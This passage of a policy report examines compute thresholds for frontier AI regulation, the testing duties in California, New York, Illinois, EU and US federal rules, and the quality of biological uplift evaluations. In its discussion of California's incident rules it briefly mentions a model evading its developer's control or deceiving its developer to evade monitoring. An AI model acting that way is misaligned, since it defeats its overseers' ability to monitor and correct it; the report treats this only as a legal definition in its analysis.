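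The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for these definitions. When the 2023 order was issued, no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so its drafters could not have checked whether models above the threshold were more dangerous than those below it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to cross the threshold, in February 2025.

The gap between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American threshold of 10²⁶ also matters because major models have fallen within it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵. They were the largest models in its data for 2023 and 2024, respectively.

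### David Sacks's objection

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The next day David Sacks, who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized the bill's compute threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

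Sacks is right about the compute threshold taken alone, because many start-ups could afford a training run costing around $14 million. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the company's June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and that framework also has a financial test. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $80 million and spends $200 million a year on research would fall outside it. If the bill keeps that test, it would cover few small companies, though more would cross the revenue threshold as the industry grew.

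Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but his complaints are about evaluators, court orders and state laws, not the compute threshold.

### How many models the lines will catch

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), with the detailed forecast given three times the weight.

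They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes into experiments and into running models for users.

The forecast next divides the training compute among models of different sizes, using 2017–2023 data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models. The pattern was quite stable, with models ten times as large receiving roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, 90% of the compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The forecast also assumes that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. A program then draws models at random in each size range until the compute runs out, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

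| Threshold | Models in April 2025 (Epoch AI's estimates) | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In this forecast, the number of new models above a fixed compute threshold rises every year. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth in compute, which rests on a weighting that Kumar and Manning acknowledge is subjective. Epoch's database also leaves out obscure models, so the counts are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. However, some of the models will not be general-purpose or will never go on sale in Europe or the United States, so the number facing legal duties will be lower than the total.

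The Center for Data Innovation cites a newer Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those figures would mean about 55 to 105 models at the end of 2028, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of the year. Kumar and Manning's median of 81 is near the middle of that range, but this is only modest support for their forecast because both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's data.

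The Center objects that lawmakers set the threshold to cover a handful of models and that it will eventually cover a couple of hundred. This is a fair concern for an agency that has to read a report on each model. The larger number matters less for the burden on industry, since a few companies release many of the models and the laws place their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

### The criticisms of 2024

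Most of the objections to compute thresholds date from 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, set out the technical case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and prominent opponent of the bill, also criticized the thresholds. The main objections were that better algorithms, compute used when running a model, and distillation would weaken the link between training compute and capability, and that compute was a weak guide to danger anyway.

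Heim and his co-authors cite research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 16 in three years. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

Events have supported this criticism. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model performed comparably to GPT-4o, although it took less than a tenth of the compute that Kumar and Manning give for GPT-4o. Anthropic also accepts in its framework that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

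Each year, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier, while models below it gain abilities that once required exceeding it. Lawmakers should therefore raise the threshold over time if they want to monitor only the leading developers, but lower it if they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

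The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years and to consider advances in algorithms, but it allows officials only to raise them. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated aim of covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. In DNA screening, by contrast, the minimum sequence length fell as techniques improved. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold.

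**Compute at the time of use.** A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter. The Llama model above would therefore use about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a 500-token answer, and another 8 × 10¹⁵ if it first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The training total includes none of this, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do for a user who is willing to pay for longer reasoning.

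This objection was still fairly new in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Such models are now standard. Lawmakers have partly adapted by counting compute for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, but no law in the table counts the compute models use to answer users.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's ability. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text takes another 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, even under the EU's broad counting rule, which can include the compute used to generate synthetic data.

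The Center for Data Innovation lists several ways besides distillation to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, such as pruning, which removes parts of the network. Distillation is now important enough that Anthropic wants official channels for reporting unauthorised attempts to distil its models. Yet lawmakers have moved away from addressing distillation through the compute threshold. New York's original act expressly covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 replaced that clause with California's language.

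Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Heim and his co-authors agree that compute is an imprecise indicator of harm. Prediction errors fall smoothly with more compute, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. For instance, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, lawmakers can't use a scaling law to determine when a model becomes dangerous.

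Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The 2023 order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. No later measure in the table has an equivalent. The FRONTIER Act covers only models "designed for generality of output", so it would probably not cover a specialised protein design tool like those Microsoft's team used to redesign toxins, however much compute its developer used.

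Evidence from the last two years does not settle how closely training compute tracks danger, partly because there is no agreed measure of danger. It does support the narrower claim that high training compute still identifies most of the strongest models. Sacks's own figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the leaders suggests that frontier developers still pay for large training runs and use better algorithms to get more from them.

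### Compute as a first filter

Heim answered many of these criticisms by proposing a narrower use for the threshold. In 2024 he and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. The law journal article likewise recommends treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way to update it. Most developers never come near the threshold, so they do not have to prove that their models are harmless.

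Transformer, the AI policy newsletter that Hashim writes for, also defended compute thresholds in 2024. That defence predates most of today's reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap ones, so it could not have taken them into account.

The filter argument is persuasive, but it supports laws with a low compute threshold and a first duty that is easy to meet. DNA suppliers can tolerate false alarms from their screening software because a specialist reviews each flagged order, whereas nobody reviews the orders that the software passes. A compute threshold should likewise be low enough to miss very few models that warrant scrutiny. The EU comes closest to this design, with a low threshold and a chance for developers to show that their model is less capable than the leading ones. Unless they show this, however, they face substantial duties. The American laws set a high threshold, which spares more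 companies but misses more of the models that the filter is meant to catch.

The claim that compute thresholds exempt small developers has also weakened since 2024. It holds for now at 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 10²⁵ FLOP it increasingly depends on a second, financial test.

### Money, abilities and lists

Thresholds based on revenue or spending are easier to audit than compute thresholds, and they put the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. Which companies are covered depends on how a rule combines the two measures. The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers developers with high spending and some revenue, while Anthropic's framework covers those with either high revenue or high spending. The table applies four sets of rules to hypothetical developers that all offer their models in Europe and the United States.

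| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new laboratory with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue and $1.5 billion a year in AI research spending | Covered | Basic duties only | Basic duties only | Covered |
| A start-up with a model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $80 million in revenue and $200 million a year in research spending | Covered, unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
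| A large software company with a model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $2 billion a year in AI research spending | Covered, unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A small company with a distilled model of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that nearly matches the leaders | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The new laboratory might have the most dangerous model of the four, but the stricter American duties don't apply to it because it has nothing to sell yet. Anthropic's "or" closes that gap by allowing a developer to be covered without revenue. No test based on money would cover the distilled model, because such tests are meant to exempt cheap models from small companies.

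A trigger based on a model's capabilities would be closer to what people worry about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense over time. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duty applies, and a developer that doesn't want to be covered has a reason to test less thoroughly. A compute threshold could determine which developers must run the tests, and the results could then determine what else they must do.

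Regulators could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold of a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That would give a regulator a fairly steady workload. But developers would need to know the size of their rivals' training runs, which is often secret. The law could also stop covering a model because someone else had trained a larger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before.

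A regulator could instead keep a list of covered models. This has the same strengths and weaknesses as a list of pathogens, but new models appear much faster than new pathogens, so a list used as the only trigger would probably always be out of date. Letting the regulator name individual companies' products also invites lobbying and favouritism.

It works better as a supplement. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line, so it could designate the distilled model in the table. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above the compute threshold. Officials could not use this emergency power against a small distilled model below the threshold, even if they learned that it could help someone build a biological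 weapon.

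## Laws and orders on testing AI models

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. Most of the laws require something weaker than mandatory testing from those developers, though people often describe the requirements that way.

Laws and orders on testing AI models can impose four separate duties on a developer. It may have to publish a policy explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, or to run tests. It may also have to let an outside evaluator examine the model or the company's records, or get permission before releasing the model. These duties don't imply one another, since a company could publish a policy that commits it to very little testing, or test thoroughly without disclosing it.

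The table places the main rules on this scale. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Of the three American state laws, only California's applies as of December 2026.

| Rule | Publish a testing policy | Run tests | Admit an outside evaluator | Get permission | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes | As the developer's own policy provides | No, but it must disclose how far it used one | No | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
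| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | As in California | As in California | No, but it must register | A state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; policy and audit from January 2028) | Yes | As in California | Yes, a yearly auditor | No, but it must register | The auditor, a state agency and the Attorney General | As in New York |
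| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Under the code of practice, mainly to the regulator | Yes | If the Commission decides to evaluate the model | No, but the Commission can require withdrawal | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order (June 2026) | No | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | Nobody | None |

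### California's template

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). It mainly requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses test results when deciding whether to release a model, and uses outside evaluators.

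The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day of release. It summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part.

The law defines catastrophic risk quite precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

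No clause directly orders a developer to run a particular test. Instead, the state can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. This usefully turns public promises into legal duties, but it also rewards vague promises, because a commitment to "appropriate assessments" is harder to break than a commitment to a dozen named tests. New York's version is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects.

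Verification is the weakest part of the California law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. But the law gives the office no power to inspect a developer or test a model. The state depends heavily on the public reading the reports and on employees reporting problems. Developers may not retaliate against risk staff who report a serious danger, and large developers must let those staff raise concerns anonymously.

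The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of the early warnings a regulator might want would therefore go unreported unless the developer volunteered them.

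The penalty clause covers only large developers. A new laboratory with no revenue would have to publish a basic report, disclose critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

Like the early guidance on DNA screening, SB 53 largely makes existing industry practice compulsory. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks. The law adds a penalty for developers that stop publishing them and sets a minimum list of topics that those with patchy reporting must now cover.

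Much still depends on how California applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written by Ziosi and twelve colleagues, lists open choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report supports the law but says California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One contributor has since joined the office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

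### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it named no test for deciding when a risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She wrote in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

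Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced most of New York's RAISE Act with California's language. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. Hochul had a fair point about specificity, but legislators responded by removing the hardest duty, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, instead of defining it more precisely.

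The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the state a better-equipped regulator than California has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements. Developers each pay a share of the office's costs, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours.

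A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. No clause lets the office reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. Illinois has the same requirement, but companies must renew the statement every year there and every two years in New York.

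Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template as the California and New York laws. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

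Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. A developer that meets the threshold in the framework can pass the audit even if that threshold is dangerously lax.

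The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The November 2026 policy will be tougher on DNA suppliers, because a government agency will test them with fake orders.

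Illinois officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction. A regulator who suspects a company has hidden an embarrassing finding may therefore have to go to court or rely on an employee to come forward.

The act also takes effect a year before its framework and audit duties, which begin in January 2028. The duty to publish summaries of tests "conducted pursuant to" the framework has no delayed start, so it applies before the framework is required. This will matter little for companies that already have a framework under California's law, as nearly all of them probably do.

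### Europe's duty to test

The EU AI Act is the only binding rule in the table that expressly requires developers to test their models. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

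These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or, if necessary, to its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

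A provider can still put a model on sale without waiting for the Commission to approve it, and the Commission then has to find a reason to act. But the penalties are much heavier than in the United States. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. California's attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations, each drawing the maximum penalty, to match the EU fine.

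Article 55 refers to "the state of the art" but doesn't specify a test protocol. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out much of the procedure. A company that signs it agrees to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also agrees to write a framework with its own risk tiers, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send the Commission a report on each model.

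Signatories to the code must also use independent external evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic because there are so few qualified evaluators, but a company that doesn't want outside evaluation has little reason to search hard.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company must show compliance either by following the code or in some other way. Meta declined to sign when the code was published, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision exempted the company from Article 55.

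### A voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government has taken almost the opposite approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up government tests but does not require developers to take part. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is advanced enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

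The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A developer can decline altogether, which makes the limit less important. The order also bars using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

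In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, written before the details were final, Hess (2026) noted doubts about the review process, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was really voluntary. The last doubt is reasonable, because a company that sells to federal agencies, or hopes to, may not feel free to refuse.

The government met its 1 August deadline but told the public little about the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final, gave no details, and said the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. CBS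 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. It doesn't require secrecy for the framework, which sets out how a developer asks for a review and what happens next.

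Secrecy also affects competition, because a large company that has read the rules can prepare for them while a smaller rival has to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

### One new model under two texts

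Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a model above the compute threshold in March 2028. It wants to sell the model in Illinois, and both the Illinois act and the federal order still read as they do now. Under the Illinois act, the company must take these steps:

1. File its annual disclosure statement and pay its share of the state agency's costs, if it hasn't already.
2. Assess the model in the way its published framework describes, and compare the results with the framework's thresholds.
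3. Follow the framework's process for reviewing those results before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. If it uses the model internally, it also sends the agency summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months.
4. Publish a transparency report by the day of release, with the test summaries in a machine-readable format.
5. Report any critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
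6. Hire an independent auditor each year, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The act doesn't define the test at step 2. The company decides in its own framework which test to use, what score counts as a pass, whether to test the model with its safeguards switched on, and how much help with a weapon counts as "expert-level assistance".

If the model does badly, the act doesn't stop the company from releasing it. The framework might, because the company can be fined for breaking it. But the company can amend its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On a plain reading, it could raise a threshold one day, release the model the next and explain the change a few weeks later. The main deterrent would be embarrassment, because the company would still have to describe the test results honestly on the day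 of release.

Under the federal order, the same company would do the following, if it chose to take part:

1. Ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model.
2. Let the government assess its cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark, and wait for the NSA's director to decide.
3. If the model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of access, under agreed terms on confidentiality and intellectual property.
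4. Work with officials to choose trusted partners who will get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.
5. Release the model when it likes.

One advantage of the order over the Illinois act is that the government has to define the test, so a developer can't choose an easy one. But the public can't see the benchmark or the threshold. The order doesn't specify what officials should do with their 30 days, what result would be worrying, or what the developer should fix. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't be reviewed.

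The Illinois act makes information public about tests that the company designed. The order covers tests that the government designed, but the information they produce is secret. Neither would give an outside expert enough information to judge whether a particular model is safe. Combining them would help, although the company might have to leave the federal results out of its Illinois report, since state law allows redactions for national security.

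### Bills and drafts

Most of the proposals before legislators in late 2026 would move further towards outside evaluators or a power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan is more developed than their June discussion draft, and it limits audits and outside verification to the larger developers.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but developers would not need permission to release one, and the Secretary would have to justify any suspension. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, so the details may change. Like the DNA screening bills, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

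A Senate draft would let the federal government block AI models. Anthropic's draft bill could also allow blocking models, but "only if they threaten over $1 billion", according to TechSpot's headline. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, so it is closer to an agenda than a policy ask.

Massachusetts bill S.3228 deals with independent evaluators. In early December it was in conference, where the two chambers negotiate a common text. A state law that specified who may evaluate a model, and under what conditions, could supply something the Illinois audit needs. Australia's government is also planning new AI rules, but these plans don't yet give developers anything to comply with.

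### State rules and federal preemption

All three state laws could lose much of their force if Congress replaced them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to limit state laws without Congress. An order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

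An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so agencies have to persuade a court or put pressure on the state in other ways. The June 2026 order doesn't help them much because it sets no binding standard for developers, which makes it difficult to argue that a state's publication duty conflicts with one.

States have also prepared for a federal law that leaves theirs in place. In California and New York, officials can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state one, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict as its own. An unpublished voluntary framework is very unlikely to qualify.

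Before signing the Illinois bill, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the President "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. He presented state action as a substitute for federal law. That is a good argument for state rules until a federal law exists, but a weaker one for keeping separate rules afterwards. That case would then depend mainly on whether the federal law requires at least as much as the states did. A federal law that displaced the Illinois audit without replacing it would reduce outside scrutiny while appearing to strengthen national oversight.

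### The industry's objections

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and open-source work. Support from the largest developers is some evidence that the duties are affordable, but weaker evidence that they are demanding, since both companies already had frameworks and testing teams.

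A company's published test results could become evidence against it in a liability case. The three laws limit this risk by letting only the attorney general sue for civil penalties, though the New York and Illinois agencies can themselves levy the daily fines for disclosure failures. The New York and Illinois acts also expressly create no private right to sue, and New York preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. However, the laws don't limit rights that people already have, so an injured person could presumably still cite a transparency report in an ordinary negligence case. Companies might respond by testing less or writing less down, which would defeat much of the purpose.

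The objection about standards is more persuasive. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed their standards over many decades, and nobody has had time to do the same for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The deadline may speed up that work, as the prospect of a DNA screening mandate did for NIST's benchmark. If it doesn't, companies will buy whatever audits are available, and the first ones may do little more than confirm that the paperwork is in order.

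Open-source developers can't easily monitor how people use or modify a model once they have published its parameters. The state laws partly address this by placing most duties at or before release and by covering only developers of very large models. California's and New York's definitions also require that the developer itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so they shouldn't cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's published model. The Illinois wording is less explicit, but the agency could easily clarify it through guidance.

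Some critics also object that state rules differ. So far the differences are small, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions and duties. A developer can write one framework for all three states and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The objection will grow stronger if New York's office uses its rulemaking power to add requirements, or if more states write their own versions of the audit.

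Several of these disputes are partly about how much detail a law should contain. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it isn't a reason to let developers choose the tests. A regulator could keep a list of approved tests and update it, much as NIST will do for sequences of concern. The EU's code of practice comes closer to this, and New York's office could move in the same direction without a new law.

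## Whether AI evaluations can support a legal duty

A regulator can keep a list of approved tests only if some tests are good enough to approve. Roadside breath testing is a useful comparison because courts already rely on it. The device measures alcohol, which is closely tied to the danger, and two officers who test the same driver should get nearly the same reading. A driver could lower the reading by blowing weakly, so the device rejects a short breath. Its makers know roughly how far off a reading can be, and the law states what happens to a driver above the limit.

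A law that relies on an AI evaluation needs the same five things. The test should measure the hazard itself, or something close to it, and different testers should get the same result. It should draw out the model's full ability (researchers call this elicitation), because a model may do much better with different instructions or tools. Regulators should know the test's error rates. And each result should lead to a decision written down beforehand. NIST's tests of DNA screeners come fairly close to meeting these requirements, mainly because NIST could look up which organism each fragment came from. There is no equivalent reference for how dangerous an AI model is.

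Developers and governments have put a lot of work into testing whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, so it is fair to judge the field by these tests.

### Exam questions and paper plans

The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such tests are fairly reliable because anyone with the same questions, settings and answer key should get a similar score.

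But these benchmarks measure knowledge, which is only part of the path to harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they leave out the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. Experts also write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

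Uplift trials measure the hazard more directly. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then measure the uplift, which is the difference in what the two groups achieve. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack.

| Study | Participants | Internet-only group? | Result |
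|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise (2023) | 9 to 12 students without scientific training | No | The researchers thought models would make dangerous agents widely accessible |
| RAND (2024) | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3 (2024) | Not disclosed | Yes | "Minor uplift", of unclear statistical significance |

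The student exercise can't show uplift, because the students might have found the same information with a search engine. The later studies fixed this, but they still dealt with information and planning, and nobody had to make anything work in a laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. This conclusion relies heavily on null results from small groups, and a trial with 45 people can easily miss a fairly large effect. Their advice to governments is more convincing. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps from an idea to an attack, and they warned against "relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". The warning is sensible even though four of the thirteen writers worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers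 with a commercial interest in the question.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, ran a study of the kind that had been missing, an in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest such trial.

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and participants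 had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

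| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
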